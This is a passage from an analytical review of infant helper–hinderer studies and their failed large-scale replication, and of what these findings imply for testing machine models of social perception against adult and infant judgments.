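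Expectations built into an analysis in this way are called a prior, and a strong prior can pull the estimate away from the data. Suppose an analyst centres the prior on 64% and gives it as much weight as 302 infants. Combining it with the 302 real infants, slightly fewer than half of whom chose the helper, yields an estimate of about 57%, which looks like a modest preference for helpers. In the ManyBabies analysis, the strong prior reversed the sign of the estimated effect, so its direction matched earlier studies rather than the infants' own choices.

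Such an estimate does not contradict a Bayes factor in favour of chance. The Bayes factor measures how badly the prior expectation predicted the data, while the estimate starts from that expectation and adjusts it using the data. Because the prior predicted the data so badly, it is sensible to stop relying on it, and the raw percentages are the better guide here.

Simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If the true rate were 64%, the standard error for 302 infants, which measures how far a sample's percentage typically strays from the true one, would be

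√(0.64 × 0.36 / 302) ≈ 0.028

and the observed rate would lie

(0.640 − 0.493) / 0.028 ≈ 5.3

standard errors below the prediction. A gap of two is already unusual.

This calculation treats the infants as independent, although infants tested in the same laboratory may make similar choices because they met the same experimenters. With an average of about eight infants per laboratory in the social condition, such clustering could increase the standard error only by a limited amount. The gap would fall to two standard errors only if nearly all the infants in each laboratory had made the same choice.

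A weak preference is still possible. The 95% confidence interval around 49.34%, again ignoring clustering, runs from about 44% to 55%. This excludes both Tan's 58% and the 64%, but includes, say, 53%. A study of 16 or 32 infants would be unlikely to detect a preference that small.

### Why the infants might have shown no preference

The most straightforward explanation Lucca and colleagues considered is that infants of this age do not prefer helpers. Perhaps the preference develops later. Woo and Hamlin's unpublished results fit this, since only their oldest group clearly chose the helper. A 2018 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues also fits, as it found a weak preference at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants. But Schlingloff and colleagues found no preference in 15-month-olds, and Cowell and Decety found none in one-year-olds. Neither Margoni and Surian nor Tan found that the preference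 changes with age.

The hill scenario may be the only one that fails to replicate, perhaps because infants have to understand that a wooden shape with eyes wants to be at the top of a slope. The goal is easier to recognize in the ball scenario, where a bear turns to the rabbit that has its ball and holds out its arms. The higher average for giving and taking supports this explanation. However, it would not explain why Salvadori and colleagues twice failed to replicate the box scenario. It would also mean giving up the hill study's result, which was the original evidence that infants evaluate helpers at all.

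The film itself may be why infants did not show the preference. It was fast, and the team had not checked in a pilot study that it could produce the preference. Tan's finding about live shows and the disappointing results from Woo and Hamlin's animations both lend this explanation some support. But Scola and colleagues got a preference from a film, so infants can evidently respond to filmed helpers in at least one scenario. The missing pilot is the more serious problem because, without a display that is known to work, nobody can tell whether infants don't care about helping or could not follow the film.

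Laboratories also differ in how well their experimenters make infants comfortable enough to reach towards a stranger. Woo and colleagues add that the laboratories tested infants shortly after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when babies had met few people and may have been especially wary. Wariness could make reaching less informative, but they offer no direct evidence that it did so here.

Differences between laboratories could have hidden a preference for the helper in some of them, but not in most unless infants in the rest preferred the hinderer. If a third of the infants had been in laboratories where 64% chose the helper, and the rest in laboratories where choices were random, the overall figure would have been about 55%, at the top of the confidence interval.

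The laboratories excluded 451 of the 1,018 infants (44%), a high rate but not far above the 37% (19 of 51) that Schlingloff and colleagues excluded. These exclusions could have hidden a preference for helpers if the excluded infants mostly favoured them. If the exclusion rate was the same in both conditions, about 240 infants dropped out of the social condition. About 82% of those infants would have had to favour the helper for the whole group to have had a 64% preference. That seems unlikely for infants who were fussy, inattentive or unwilling to choose. Tan also found that results did not differ systematically in experiments that excluded more infants for failing to make a clear choice.

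The exclusions therefore seem the weakest of these explanations, and the film seems to me the hardest to dismiss without another experiment.

### Evidence since the large study

Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, wrote that the result calls a foundational finding of moral psychology into question. Hamlin, who had helped run the study, continued to test the preference with other methods.

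Researchers showed five-day-old babies two looping films side by side, one of a friendly interaction and one of an unfriendly one. In one experiment, a figure approached another in the friendly film and moved away from it in the unfriendly one. In two other experiments, the films showed helping and hindering. The babies looked longer at the friendly films, but had no such preference when the researchers altered the films so that the figures no longer interacted. Hamlin, quoted in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*, pointed out that babies this young have almost no social experience, and suggested that the result could reveal something important about human nature.

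The altered films make it less likely that the newborns were just attracted to a certain kind of movement. But the researchers measured which event the newborns watched, whereas the hill study measured which character babies chose afterward. A baby can find helping more interesting to watch without remembering who helped, let alone liking the helper for it. The newborn result therefore doesn't replicate the 2007 finding, and the failure of the hill scenario at six months doesn't contradict the newborn result.

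Woo and colleagues came closer to the original question. They used the ball scenario with 11-month-olds over video calls and measured looking instead of reaching. The infants sat at home with a parent who had been told to look away. The experimenter used a folder to cover the part of the screen showing the puppets, to avoid knowing which rabbit was the helper.

In the first experiment, 24 infants watched a bear lose its ball eight times. One rabbit returned it four times and another ran off with it four times. Both rabbits then appeared on the screen together for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?" The infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.06 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.58 seconds. They spent 61% of their looking time on the helper, and 22 of the 24 looked at the helper longer.

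The 61% is a share of looking time, so it is not comparable with the percentages of infants who reached for a helper in other experiments. The comparable figure is 22 of 24 infants, or 92%, about as strong as the 2007 result. The researchers also registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favourable one afterwards.

Woo and colleagues think they succeeded where others failed because the ball scenario is more effective and looking is a more sensitive measure. An infant reaches only once, perhaps carelessly, but a coder can record where it looks for the whole 30 seconds, and no stranger needs to be in the room. Tan's figures partly fit this explanation. The average effect was larger in looking-time studies than in manual ones, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Tan calculated that 23 infants would be enough to detect the looking-time effect.

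The experiment differed from the 37-laboratory study in scenario, age, setting and measure, so it can't show which of these changes mattered. It also had no control for the movements themselves. The helper rolls the ball and the hinderer carries it away, so an infant might simply prefer to look at a rabbit that rolls balls. Ruling that out would take a control in which the bear doesn't want the ball. And since Hamlin was one of the researchers, the concern that the preference appears mainly in one group's work remains.

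### Helpers who sometimes hinder

Woo and colleagues then tested how infants respond to a character that does not always act the same way. In their second experiment, 48 infants saw two rabbits act five times each. For half of the infants, one rabbit always hindered, while the other helped four times and then hindered. For the other half, one rabbit always helped, while the other hindered four times and then helped.

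The result depended on the analysis. In the preregistered analysis, the infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, for 12.01 seconds against 9.64, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers later realised they had not accounted for the fact that an infant looking at one rabbit cannot be looking at the other. When they used each infant's share of looking time instead, the more helpful rabbit's share was 54%, which did not differ significantly from half. Only 27 of the 48 infants looked at it longer.

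The infants also did not clearly notice the change in behaviour. They looked for 11.10 seconds after the inconsistent rabbit's last act, up from 9.57 seconds the time before. For the rabbit that behaved consistently, looking time rose from 10.21 to 10.40 seconds, and the first increase was not significantly larger than the second. The infants might have preferred the more helpful rabbit without noticing its final act.

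In the third experiment, with 69 infants, the researchers moved the odd act to the beginning, so both rabbits started out the same way and then one switched for its remaining four turns. If infants keep a running average of good and bad behaviour, the order should not matter. But they looked at the more helpful rabbit for 8.79 seconds and at the other for 7.99, not a significant difference, and 35 of the 69 looked longer at the more helpful one.

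Perhaps infants give most weight to what they see first, as adults often do when forming impressions. Woo and colleagues rightly treat the evidence for this as tentative, since the second experiment may not have found a preference at all. They also consider that infants' social evaluation may be so fragile that one odd act in five is enough to disrupt it. This would help explain why so many replications have failed. It is harder to reconcile with other experiments in which infants seem to consider what a helper knew or intended, since those tasks should be more demanding. However, many of those experiments are small, and doubts about the simple preference also apply to findings that build on it.

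### A higher average than the large study suggests

The newest meta-analysis supports the preference more strongly than Tan's did. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026) combined 181 results from 4,036 infants, this time counting looking as well as manual choice. On average, 64% of infants preferred the character that had behaved well (confidence interval 61% to 68%). The preference was similar across ages, measures and types of scenario, but differed between live and filmed shows.

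They detected no publication bias, but they did find smaller effects in larger samples. This often happens because small studies are published only when they find an effect. But it can also happen if researchers who test many infants tend to use films or test each infant less carefully. The average alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but if selective publication is partly responsible, 64% is too high.

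How can the average be 64% when the largest single study found 49%? Part of the answer lies in how such averages work. A random-effects meta-analysis, the kind that Margoni and Surian used in 2018, assumes that the true effect varies from one experiment to another. It therefore gives each result a weight of

1 / (variance between experiments + sampling variance of this one)

Margoni and Surian estimated the variance between experiments at 0.27. On the same scale, the sampling variance is about 0.22 for an experiment with 20 infants and about 0.013 for one with 302. If the 302 infants entered the calculation as a single result, that result would have only about 1.7 times the weight of an experiment with 20. Without the variance between experiments, it would have about 16 times the weight.

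This weighting is reasonable for estimating what happens in a typical experiment on infants' social preferences, whatever its scenario. It is poor for judging whether the hill scenario works, because dozens of small experiments on sharing, giving and comforting can outweigh the one large experiment on hills. For filmed hill events in the first year of life, the 37-laboratory result is much better evidence than the average.

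The ball scenario has the best record of the three, with positive results from Hamlin's group and from Scola and colleagues, but no one has yet tested it on a similar scale. A convincing test would study several hundred infants in laboratories unconnected with the original group, include a control in which the bear doesn't want its ball, and measure both reaching and looking, so that a failure of one measure would not be mistaken for a failure of the other.

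## What the infant results imply for tests of machines

The hill study, which influenced the machine tests, failed to replicate in 37 laboratories, but the evidence for the help-or-hinder model came from adults watching mazes. *Developmental and computational perspectives on infant social cognition* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2010) announced a conference session for infant researchers and modellers, including Hamlin's group and the inverse-planning group. The paper described infant research as an inspiration for the models, and introduced the help-or-hinder model by mentioning infants who understand attempts to climb a hill or open a box. Whether the failed replication weakens the evidence from adults depends on what a baby has to do to pass the hill test.

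### From a reach to a label

To choose the helper because it helped, an infant has to recognize that the climber wants to reach the top, classify one push as help and the other as hindrance, prefer the helper, and reach for it. An adult who labels the scene needs only the first two steps.

If 80% of infants manage each of the four steps, the steps are independent, and infants who fail at any of them choose at random, then about 41% (0.8⁴) would choose the helper for the right reason. Half of the rest would choose it by luck, bringing the total to about 70%. That total would fall to 53% if only 10% of infants cared who had helped, or if 80% cared but only 10% understood what the climber wanted. Both possibilities fit the large study, whose confidence interval reached 55%, so researchers cannot tell from its result which step failed.

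The result should somewhat lower confidence that infants understand the hill events. It gives no reason to doubt that adults understand such scenes, because adults can say what they think is happening and their average answers are highly consistent.

### Bonobos that chose the hinderer

Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, found that an observer can tell a helper from a hinderer and, unlike the infants, prefer the hinderer. They showed 24 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo animated hill events modelled on the 2007 study. After each showing, the bonobo chose between paper cut-outs of the two characters, each lying on a piece of apple. The bonobos chose the hinderer on 62.5% of trials. Eleven favoured the hinderer overall and two favoured the helper. When an eyeless circle that never moved by itself replaced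 the climber, they chose the character that pushed it down on 44% of trials, so they did not generally prefer characters that push things down.

Krupenye and Hare then used human actors. One person dropped a toy, a second tried to return it and a third snatched it away. The 22 bonobos had no clear preference as a group, though the 14 adults chose the snatcher 61% of the time. In a further experiment with 18 adults, the researchers first tested which of two people each bonobo preferred, then gave that person the helper's role. Ten bonobos shifted their preference towards the hinderer and three shifted towards the helper. Some of that shift would probably have happened anyway, because a preference measured over four trials is partly luck and tends to shrink when measured again.

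The researchers suspect that bonobos are attracted to dominant individuals, who make useful allies. In support of this, bonobos preferred an animated shape that repeatedly drove another from a favoured spot, but showed no preference when the same movements happened at separate times. The hill result therefore may not show that bonobos recognise hindering, since they might see the hinderer as the winner of a contest without working out that it had stopped the climber from reaching a goal.

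Anyone who scored the bonobos in Krupenye and Hare's experiments by how often they chose the helper would rate them below chance, although they clearly told the characters apart. The experiments therefore support separating recognition from preference. They are weaker evidence for the main conclusion Krupenye and Hare drew, that humans differ from other apes, because that comparison relies on infants preferring helpers.

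### Tests scored on adults' answers

The infant replications barely affect comparisons between models and adults, such as the maze experiment and the tests of SocialGNN. They also do not affect tests that use known goals, such as *MuMA-ToM*, whose categories of helping and hindering do not depend on infant studies.

Many such papers mention infants only as background. Qin and Isik, for example, write that many of the abilities behind social perception are present in infancy and shared with other primates, citing the bonobo study for the claim about primates. Their results come from adults' ratings and don't depend on either claim. The measured agreement between models and adults in these papers is still valid, but it isn't evidence that a model has captured something babies do.

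### A model compared with infants' choices

The main evidence in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) is infants' choices. Hamlin had joined the inverse-planning researchers to ask whether ten-month-olds take account of what a helper knows. Helping and hindering had looked different in earlier infant studies, but here both consisted of lifting a door.

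A lion puppet appears behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck stands in front of one and a flower in front of the other. The lion grasps the same toy four times, even though the toys swap places between grasps. Doors then block both openings, and the lion jumps but cannot get over the wall. Two elephants take turns letting it through, three times each. One elephant always lifts the door to the toy the lion had grasped, and the other always lifts the door to the other toy. The infant then chooses between the elephants.

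Ninety infants took part, 30 in each of three versions. In one, the elephants were on stage while the lion chose between the toys. In another, they were absent then, so they could not know which toy the lion preferred. In the third, they were present, but the lion had only one toy to grasp, so its grasp was not evidence of a preference.

The model infers the lion's preference from its grasps and assumes that an elephant that saw them infers the same. A helpful elephant opens the door to the toy it thinks the lion wants. An elephant that saw nothing might open either door even if it meant to help, so its choice is not evidence of its intentions. To predict infants' choices, the researchers compared the model's helpfulness ratings for the two elephants. When the elephants had seen the lion choose, the model rated one about three times as helpful as the other, so the researchers predicted that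 75% of infants would choose it. The table gives the share of infants expected to choose the elephant that opened the door to the previously grasped toy.

| Account of infants' choices | Elephants saw the lion choose | Elephants were absent | Lion had only one toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants consider the lion's preference and the elephants' knowledge | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Infants consider only the lion's preference | 75% | 75% | 50% |
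| Infants treat any grasped toy as the goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Infants choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What the infants did | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The full model fits best, but the strength of the evidence depends on which alternative it is compared with. Hamlin and colleagues calculated Bayes factors that assumed only that a predicted preference would be above 50%. The data favoured the full model over random choice by about 117 to 1, and over the account in which any grasped toy counts as the goal by 34 to 1. They favoured it over the account that ignores the elephants' knowledge by only 5.8 to 1. The full model and this last account make different predictions only for the version in which the elephants were absent, so the paper's most distinctive claim depends on how 30 infants behaved in that version.

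The full model predicts chance in two of the three versions, but infants would also choose at chance if they were confused or bored. When the elephants were absent at the start, infants saw less of them, which may have made the elephants harder to tell apart later. The case for the model therefore depends on the result of 24 out of 30 infants reflecting a real preference.

The 37 laboratories did not test this scenario, so their results do not refute the elephant experiment. They do make such a strong preference harder to believe, because the elephant experiment used the same measure at a similar age and came from Hamlin's laboratory. If the true rate were 64%, as the newest meta-analysis estimates, at least 24 of 30 infants would choose that elephant in about one experiment in 20. At Tan's 58%, this would happen in about one in 100. However, accidental hints are unlikely, because an observer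 who watched the puppet shows could not guess which elephant the puppeteer might want the infant to choose. The result is still evidence that some infants consider what a helper knows, but other laboratories need to replicate it on a large scale before anyone uses it to validate a model.

The design is valuable whatever the infants did, because the door-lifting looks the same in all three versions and a system that judges the act by its appearance cannot get them all right. Researchers could show the versions to machines and use adults' judgments as the correct labels, so the test would not depend on whom babies like.

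### Benchmarks built from infant experiments

Some benchmarks depend on infant research, but mainly on findings about goals. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark of Gandhi and colleagues has five kinds of task. In each episode, eight trials show how an agent behaves, and the model must then rate an implausible ending as more surprising than a plausible one. The implausible ending usually looks more like the earlier trials, so a model that relies on visual similarity will tend to fail.

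One task comes from a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, than when it reached for the ball in its new place. They seemed to expect the hand to keep reaching for the same object. Another task comes from a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues, in which 12-month-olds saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. Once the obstacle was gone, they were surprised if the circle still took the detour. The other tasks test whether a model ties a preference to a particular agent, predicts that an agent will settle for its second choice when a wall blocks the first, and treats fetching a key as only a means to an end.

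None of these tasks tests whether infants like helpers. The closest connection is a 2003 study by Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom, which Gandhi and colleagues cite among several on preferences. According to Hamlin and colleagues, it found that infants expect a character to prefer someone who helped it. The infants' own choices in the hill study are not direct evidence about what they expect a character to prefer.

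In 2021, Shu and colleagues published AGENT, a benchmark that also tests whether models expect agents to pursue particular objects by efficient routes. It depends even less on the infant results, because they checked it against adults' judgments.

The findings behind these benchmarks could also fail in large replications. Gandhi and colleagues cite several studies that confirmed the efficiency result with people, puppets and geometric shapes, both live and on film, so the effect does not depend on one display. If the result still failed to replicate, researchers could no longer claim that the benchmark measures what infants know, but it would still show whether a machine expects agents to act sensibly.

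### Adults and infants as different standards

Comparing machines with adults rather than infants can change which machine looks best. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) gave a version of Woodward's test to 200 adults and eight vision-language models. (This is Shimon Ullman, not the Tomer Ullman who worked on the help-or-hinder model.) Each adult watched one video. In half the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a swinging pendulum pushed an inanimate actor such as a ball towards one of them. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose the more likely next picture.

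The expected answer was that the girl would follow the object and the ball would repeat its path. Seventy-five of 100 adults gave this answer for animate actors, and 81 of 100 did for inanimate ones. Treger and Ullman put infants' success with animate actors at roughly 75% too, but infants in Woodward's experiments were close to chance with inanimate ones. The comparison is loose because Woodward measured how long infants looked, while the adults made explicit predictions.

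| Viewer or model | Expected answer, animate actor (%) | Expected answer, inanimate actor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus do well by the adult standard, since neither differs significantly from adults in either condition. If infants were the standard, GPT-5.2 would come closest, and Qwen 3.5 Plus would score lower because its answers correctly reflect what a pendulum does to a ball. Few people would want a machine to copy that gap in infants' knowledge. Infant data help show how understanding develops, but a test of whether a machine understands ordinary events needs the adult standard or a known answer.

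The models classified actors as animate or inanimate with an average accuracy of 98%, but five of the eight scored between 35% and 53% on predicting what animate actors would do. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that actors would repeat their paths, whether animate or not, so it had the best score for inanimate actors and one of the worst for animate ones.

### Whether to build early abilities into machines

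Some researchers also argue that abilities which appear early in life are foundations for later learning, so engineers should give them to machines. A stronger claim is that people are born with these abilities, as in the subtitle of Hamlin's (2013) *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, "Evidence for an Innate ...". The hill study was the best-known evidence for this claim, and its failure to replicate weakens any proposal to build a liking for helpers into machines on the grounds that babies are born with one.

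Treger and Ullman make a different proposal, which concerns the concepts of animacy and goals. They trained two networks to predict where an actor would go next. One network's data marked each actor as animate or inanimate, without indicating what the marks meant. With 320 training sequences, this network reached perfect accuracy, while the other reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the second network only to 87%. In a later experiment, neither network received the marks. One first learned from two extra frames whether an actor could move by itself, then used this to make nearly perfect predictions. The other learned everything at once and reached about 60%, rising to 85% with its largest training set.

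In these sequences, every animate actor followed its object and every inanimate one repeated its path, so the marks supplied exactly the distinction the task required. The experiments show that a well-chosen concept can make learning much faster. Infant research is a sensible source of such concepts, but the networks would have learned just as fast if babies lacked them, so the hill study's failure does not weaken this argument. It is less clear whether large models need the help, since Qwen 3.5 Plus matched adults on the prediction test with no special training for it.

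### Lessons for designing machine tests

The infant studies are more useful to machine testers as lessons in method. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's control with an eyeless block can be adapted for machines. Suppose that a model answers "helping" for 90% of pushes that move an agent towards its goal, and for 85% of identical pushes on a block that has no goal. Nearly all of its apparent success then comes from responding to the push rather than the goal. The large infant study and Treger and Ullman's study needed controls for the same reason. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus appear equally good when tested only with animate actors, and only the inanimate condition separates them. That control is imperfect, because the pendulum appears only in the inanimate videos.

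Researchers who test machines have at least as much reason as infant researchers to register their analyses in advance. They choose the prompt, the number of frames and the scoring method, and any of these choices can determine the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0 out of 12 on the Director Task, but 12 out of 12 when the prompt asked it to state what the director can see before answering. A researcher who tried both prompts and reported only one could have argued either that the model can take the director's perspective or that it can't.

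Replication across laboratories is also harder with machines than it looks, because different teams often use the same scenes. The PHASE animations supplied the test scenes for SocialGNN, the physics-based study by Ying and colleagues, Garcia and Isik's video networks and the brain-imaging study. If the animations' designers unintentionally made friendly shapes move more slowly than hostile ones, for example, that misleading cue could affect all four studies. An independent replication would need new adult raters and new animations made by people who had not worked on the originals.

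Defenders of machine tests can reply that the tests are easy to repeat. Gandhi and colleagues designed their benchmark partly because some earlier tests had fewer than 100 episodes, and a program can generate thousands. The standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 infants choosing at random, but half a point with 10,000 independent scenes. This is an advantage over infant research, but only on the machine's side of the comparison, because people still have to label the scenes.

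However, adding more scenes does not remove a flaw that they all share. If a program always makes the helper enter from below, a model can learn to label whatever enters from below as the helper, and testing it on 10,000 scenes will only make its misleading score more precise. The dispute over the climber's loose pupils concerned this kind of flaw. Showing the same videos to more infants could not have settled it, so Hamlin had to film new videos.

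## How far adult ratings can separate one model from another

We can choose between models by how well they match adults' judgments only if the adults agree with one another and the models give different answers on enough scenes. The PHASE animations, which supplied the test scenes for SocialGNN and several later models, are good for checking both conditions because their designers know what each agent was trying to do.

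### Two agents, 36 goals and three relations

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) made 500 animations for *PHASE* in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, each 10 to 25 seconds long. Two agents move around a walled area that has a coloured landmark in each corner and contains up to two balls. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only a cone-shaped area in front of it. At every step, a planning program chooses each agent's action and a physics engine computes the resulting movements and collisions.

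Ying and colleagues list 36 possible goals, such as getting the pink ball to the yellow landmark, keeping the green agent away from the red landmark, or reaching the other agent. The relation between two agents counts as friendly if they share a goal, neutral if their goals don't conflict, and adversarial if they compete to take the same ball to different places or if one agent's goal is to stop the other from reaching its goal.

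Even when a simulator sets the agents' goals, the correct relation label depends on how the relation is defined. Malik and Isik compared people's most common answer for each of the 500 animations with a label based only on the social goals given to the simulator, and the two matched in 277 cases (55%). Under that label, agents that happened to share a goal were neutral because neither was instructed to help. PHASE's own relation labels, which take both agents' goals into account, classify 200 animations as friendly, 108 as neutral and 192 as adversarial. The totals for people's most common answers are almost the same, at 198, 112 and 190. Most of the apparent disagreement between raters and designers probably came from the choice of label.

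### How SIMPLE tests a guess

SIMPLE, the inverse-planning model that Netanyahu and colleagues published with the animations, explains a scene by trying to recreate it. Each of its hypotheses specifies what the agents want, whether one wants to help or hinder the other, and how strong they are.

SIMPLE begins with 15 hypotheses. A goal is a likely candidate if the agent ended up close to achieving it or got closer to it during the scene. SIMPLE picks the social attitudes at random, and a small neural network estimates each agent's strength from its movements.

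It then simulates every hypothesis. The planner decides what agents with those goals would do, given what each could have seen, and the physics engine produces the paths they would follow. The closer these paths are to the observed ones, the better the hypothesis fits:

P(observed paths | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−0.05 × total distance between simulated and observed paths)

A hypothesis whose paths are off by 20 units, summed over all time steps, fits about 7.4 times as well as one whose paths are off by 60.

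SIMPLE then revises each hypothesis. It picks a stretch of ten time steps, favouring stretches where the simulation went badly wrong, and proposes a replacement using only the cues in that stretch. For example, if the simulated red agent heads for a ball while the real one turns to block the green agent, that turn is more informative about what to change than the rest of the scene. SIMPLE is more likely to keep a replacement that fits the whole scene better. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that share a goal or a relation.

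SIMPLE therefore uses cues to find candidates and planning to judge them. Comparing it with a cue-based network tests whether checking the candidates by simulation adds anything, but doesn't show how much the cues contribute.

### The 2026 results and their ceiling

Ying and colleagues had 20 people judge each of the 100 test animations, and compared the share who chose each answer with the probability each model gave that answer. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. SocialGNN, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and a planning model without physics all had correlations below 0.6.

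How good is 0.78? The raters' split-half correlation for relations was 0.96, but a model could in principle score higher than that. The split-half figure compares the averages of two groups of ten people, and each of these is noisier than the average of all 20. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full average from the split-half correlation *r*:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

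For relations, this gives a reliability of 0.98. A perfect model would have no noise of its own, so its correlation with the raters' average could reach the square root of the reliability, or about 0.99. Dividing a model's squared correlation by the reliability gives the share of explainable variance the model accounts for.

| | Goals | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation | 0.92 | 0.96 |
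| Reliability of the full average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Highest correlation a model could reach | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SIMPLE's correlation with people | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Share of explainable variance | 70% | 62% |

This assumes that the published split-half figures are uncorrected, as the paper describes them. If they were already corrected, the shares would change little, to 73% and 63%. Sampling error matters more, because the confidence interval for SIMPLE's relation correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.82, which puts the share between about 51% and 69%.

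SIMPLE therefore leaves more than a third of the consistent variation in people's relation judgments unexplained. Relational cues could account for some of the unexplained variation, since Malik and Isik found that SocialGNN predicts part of people's ratings that SIMPLE does not.

The higher correlation for goals doesn't mean that SIMPLE is better at goals than at relations. For each, Ying and colleagues listed the probabilities of all possible answers, 7,200 for goals and 300 for relations, and correlated the model's list with people's. With 36 goals to choose from, most get hardly any votes, and a model can raise its correlation by giving those goals low probabilities. Suppose everybody chooses the same answer, and a model divides its probability equally between that answer and a wrong one. The correlation is 0.70 with 36 options but only 0.50 with three.

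The answer format may also have lowered Gemini's score. Each person picked one goal per agent, but Gemini's prompt required it to spread its probability over exactly ten goals and gave example values between 0.11 and 0.15. A model that always ranked the right goal first, but gave it 0.12 and divided the rest equally among nine others, would correlate with unanimous raters at only about 0.35. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also had low accuracy in competing scenes, and accuracy depends only on the top answer.

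The paper says SocialGNN learned from "the 500 training videos", but the number is probably a slip. The whole collection has 500 animations, which the paper divides into 320 for training, 80 for validation and 100 for testing. If SocialGNN had trained on all 500, it would have seen the test scenes with their answers, and its weak results would be even harder to explain. It had a harder task than in Malik and Isik's study, because it had to learn goals as well as relations. With 320 animations of two agents each, it would have had about 18 examples per goal on average. It also seems to have learned from the designers' labels, whereas Malik and Isik trained it on people's answers, so a lower correlation with human judgments is not surprising.

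### Tug-of-war scenes

When two agents compete for a ball, both often hold on to it and pull in different directions. In these scenes, people identified the agents' goals 76% of the time and SIMPLE 59% of the time. Yet SIMPLE got the relation between the agents right in 91% of the scenes, and SocialGNN in none. There were probably only eleven such scenes, since 59% matches 13 of 22 goals and 91% matches 10 of 11 relations. The confidence interval for SIMPLE's 59% runs from 41% to 77%.

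SIMPLE could infer the wrong goal and still get the relation right because it often classified a competitor as an opponent, and both count as adversarial. In one scene, red and green want the blue ball at different landmarks, and green eventually steals it. SIMPLE inferred red's goal correctly but assigned much of the probability for green's goal to keeping the ball away from red's landmark. This would be a serious mistake in a help-or-hinder test, since green is pursuing a goal that conflicts with red's, not trying to make red fail.

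SocialGNN made a different mistake, often classifying a struggle over a ball as collaboration. Two agents fighting over a ball move together, much as they do when they carry it somewhere. The relation label does expose this error, because the network marks an adversarial scene as friendly.

The planning model without physics was good at recognising neutral relations in scenes where the agents had independent goals, but it identified only 35% of the goals there. A model can recognise a neutral relation just from the agents heading for different things, but identifying whether an agent is trying to push a ball to a landmark is easier with information about whether the agent is strong enough to move it. The planning model infers goals by inverse planning, yet its correlation with people's judgments was below 0.6. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't reason about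 goals, because it may be reasoning about them with too crude a representation of the physical world.

Which model ranks higher can depend on whether the test asks about relations or goals. Netanyahu and colleagues tested two earlier neural networks on the same 100 animations. A two-level LSTM, which processes the scene as a sequence, got 77% of relations and 41% of goals right. Actor Relation Graph, which represents the connections between agents, got 61% of relations and 49% of goals right.

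### An answer key would agree with people too

People usually judge these scenes correctly, so a model can agree with them just by being correct. They chose the known relation 89% of the time. An answer key that gives the known relation a probability of 1 and the other two a probability of 0 would therefore have a correlation of at least 0.83 with people's judgments, however their mistakes were spread over the scenes. The correlation would probably be above 0.9, since the most common answer is nearly always right. SIMPLE reached 0.78. For goals, the key's correlation would be at least 0.77 and probably close to 0.9, compared with SIMPLE's 0.82.

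High agreement with adult ratings on scenes like these is mainly evidence that a model is accurate, because an answer key would also agree closely without doing any reasoning. Scenes where people make mistakes or disagree are a better test of whether a model reasons as people do.

SIMPLE also has an advantage in accuracy because it tests its hypotheses with the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the animations. When it guesses the right goals and strengths, its simulation should closely match the original. Neither the neural networks nor the human raters had such a simulator to run. SIMPLE's success is therefore good evidence that the animations contain enough information to recover the goals, but weaker evidence that people recover them by simulation.

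Netanyahu and colleagues partly address this by having three people act out the same goals with a keyboard in 100 matching scenes. They then asked 186 viewers to judge either these or the planner's versions. Viewers rated both versions about equally humanlike, at 4.06 and 3.98 out of 5. Their most common answers matched the known goals about equally often (96.5% and 97%), but matched the known relations less often when people had controlled the agents (92%, compared with 99% for the planner). The planner evidently produces believable behaviour, but the human players followed different paths, which would test SIMPLE more fairly because no planner chose them.

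### Menus, majorities and the choice of raters

Fixed answer choices make responses easy to score, but they let a model do well with partial knowledge. A model that could tell only whether two agents have anything to do with each other could answer "neutral" for unrelated agents and "friendly" for all the rest. It would be right on 308 of the 500 animations (62%), far above the 33% expected from guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of how models interpret everyday scenes, uses open-ended questions because models can answer multiple-choice ones by elimination.

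A fixed list of answers also restricts what people can report. In an early PHASE experiment, 130 people labelled the animations from a list of 23 interactions, which included both "chasing" and "playing a game of tag". If viewers had only three relations to choose from, one who saw an animation as a game of tag might call the relation friendly, while another who saw it as a chase might call it adversarial. A researcher would record the disagreement without learning what either viewer had seen. Viewers also couldn't report that one agent was friendly and the other wasn't.

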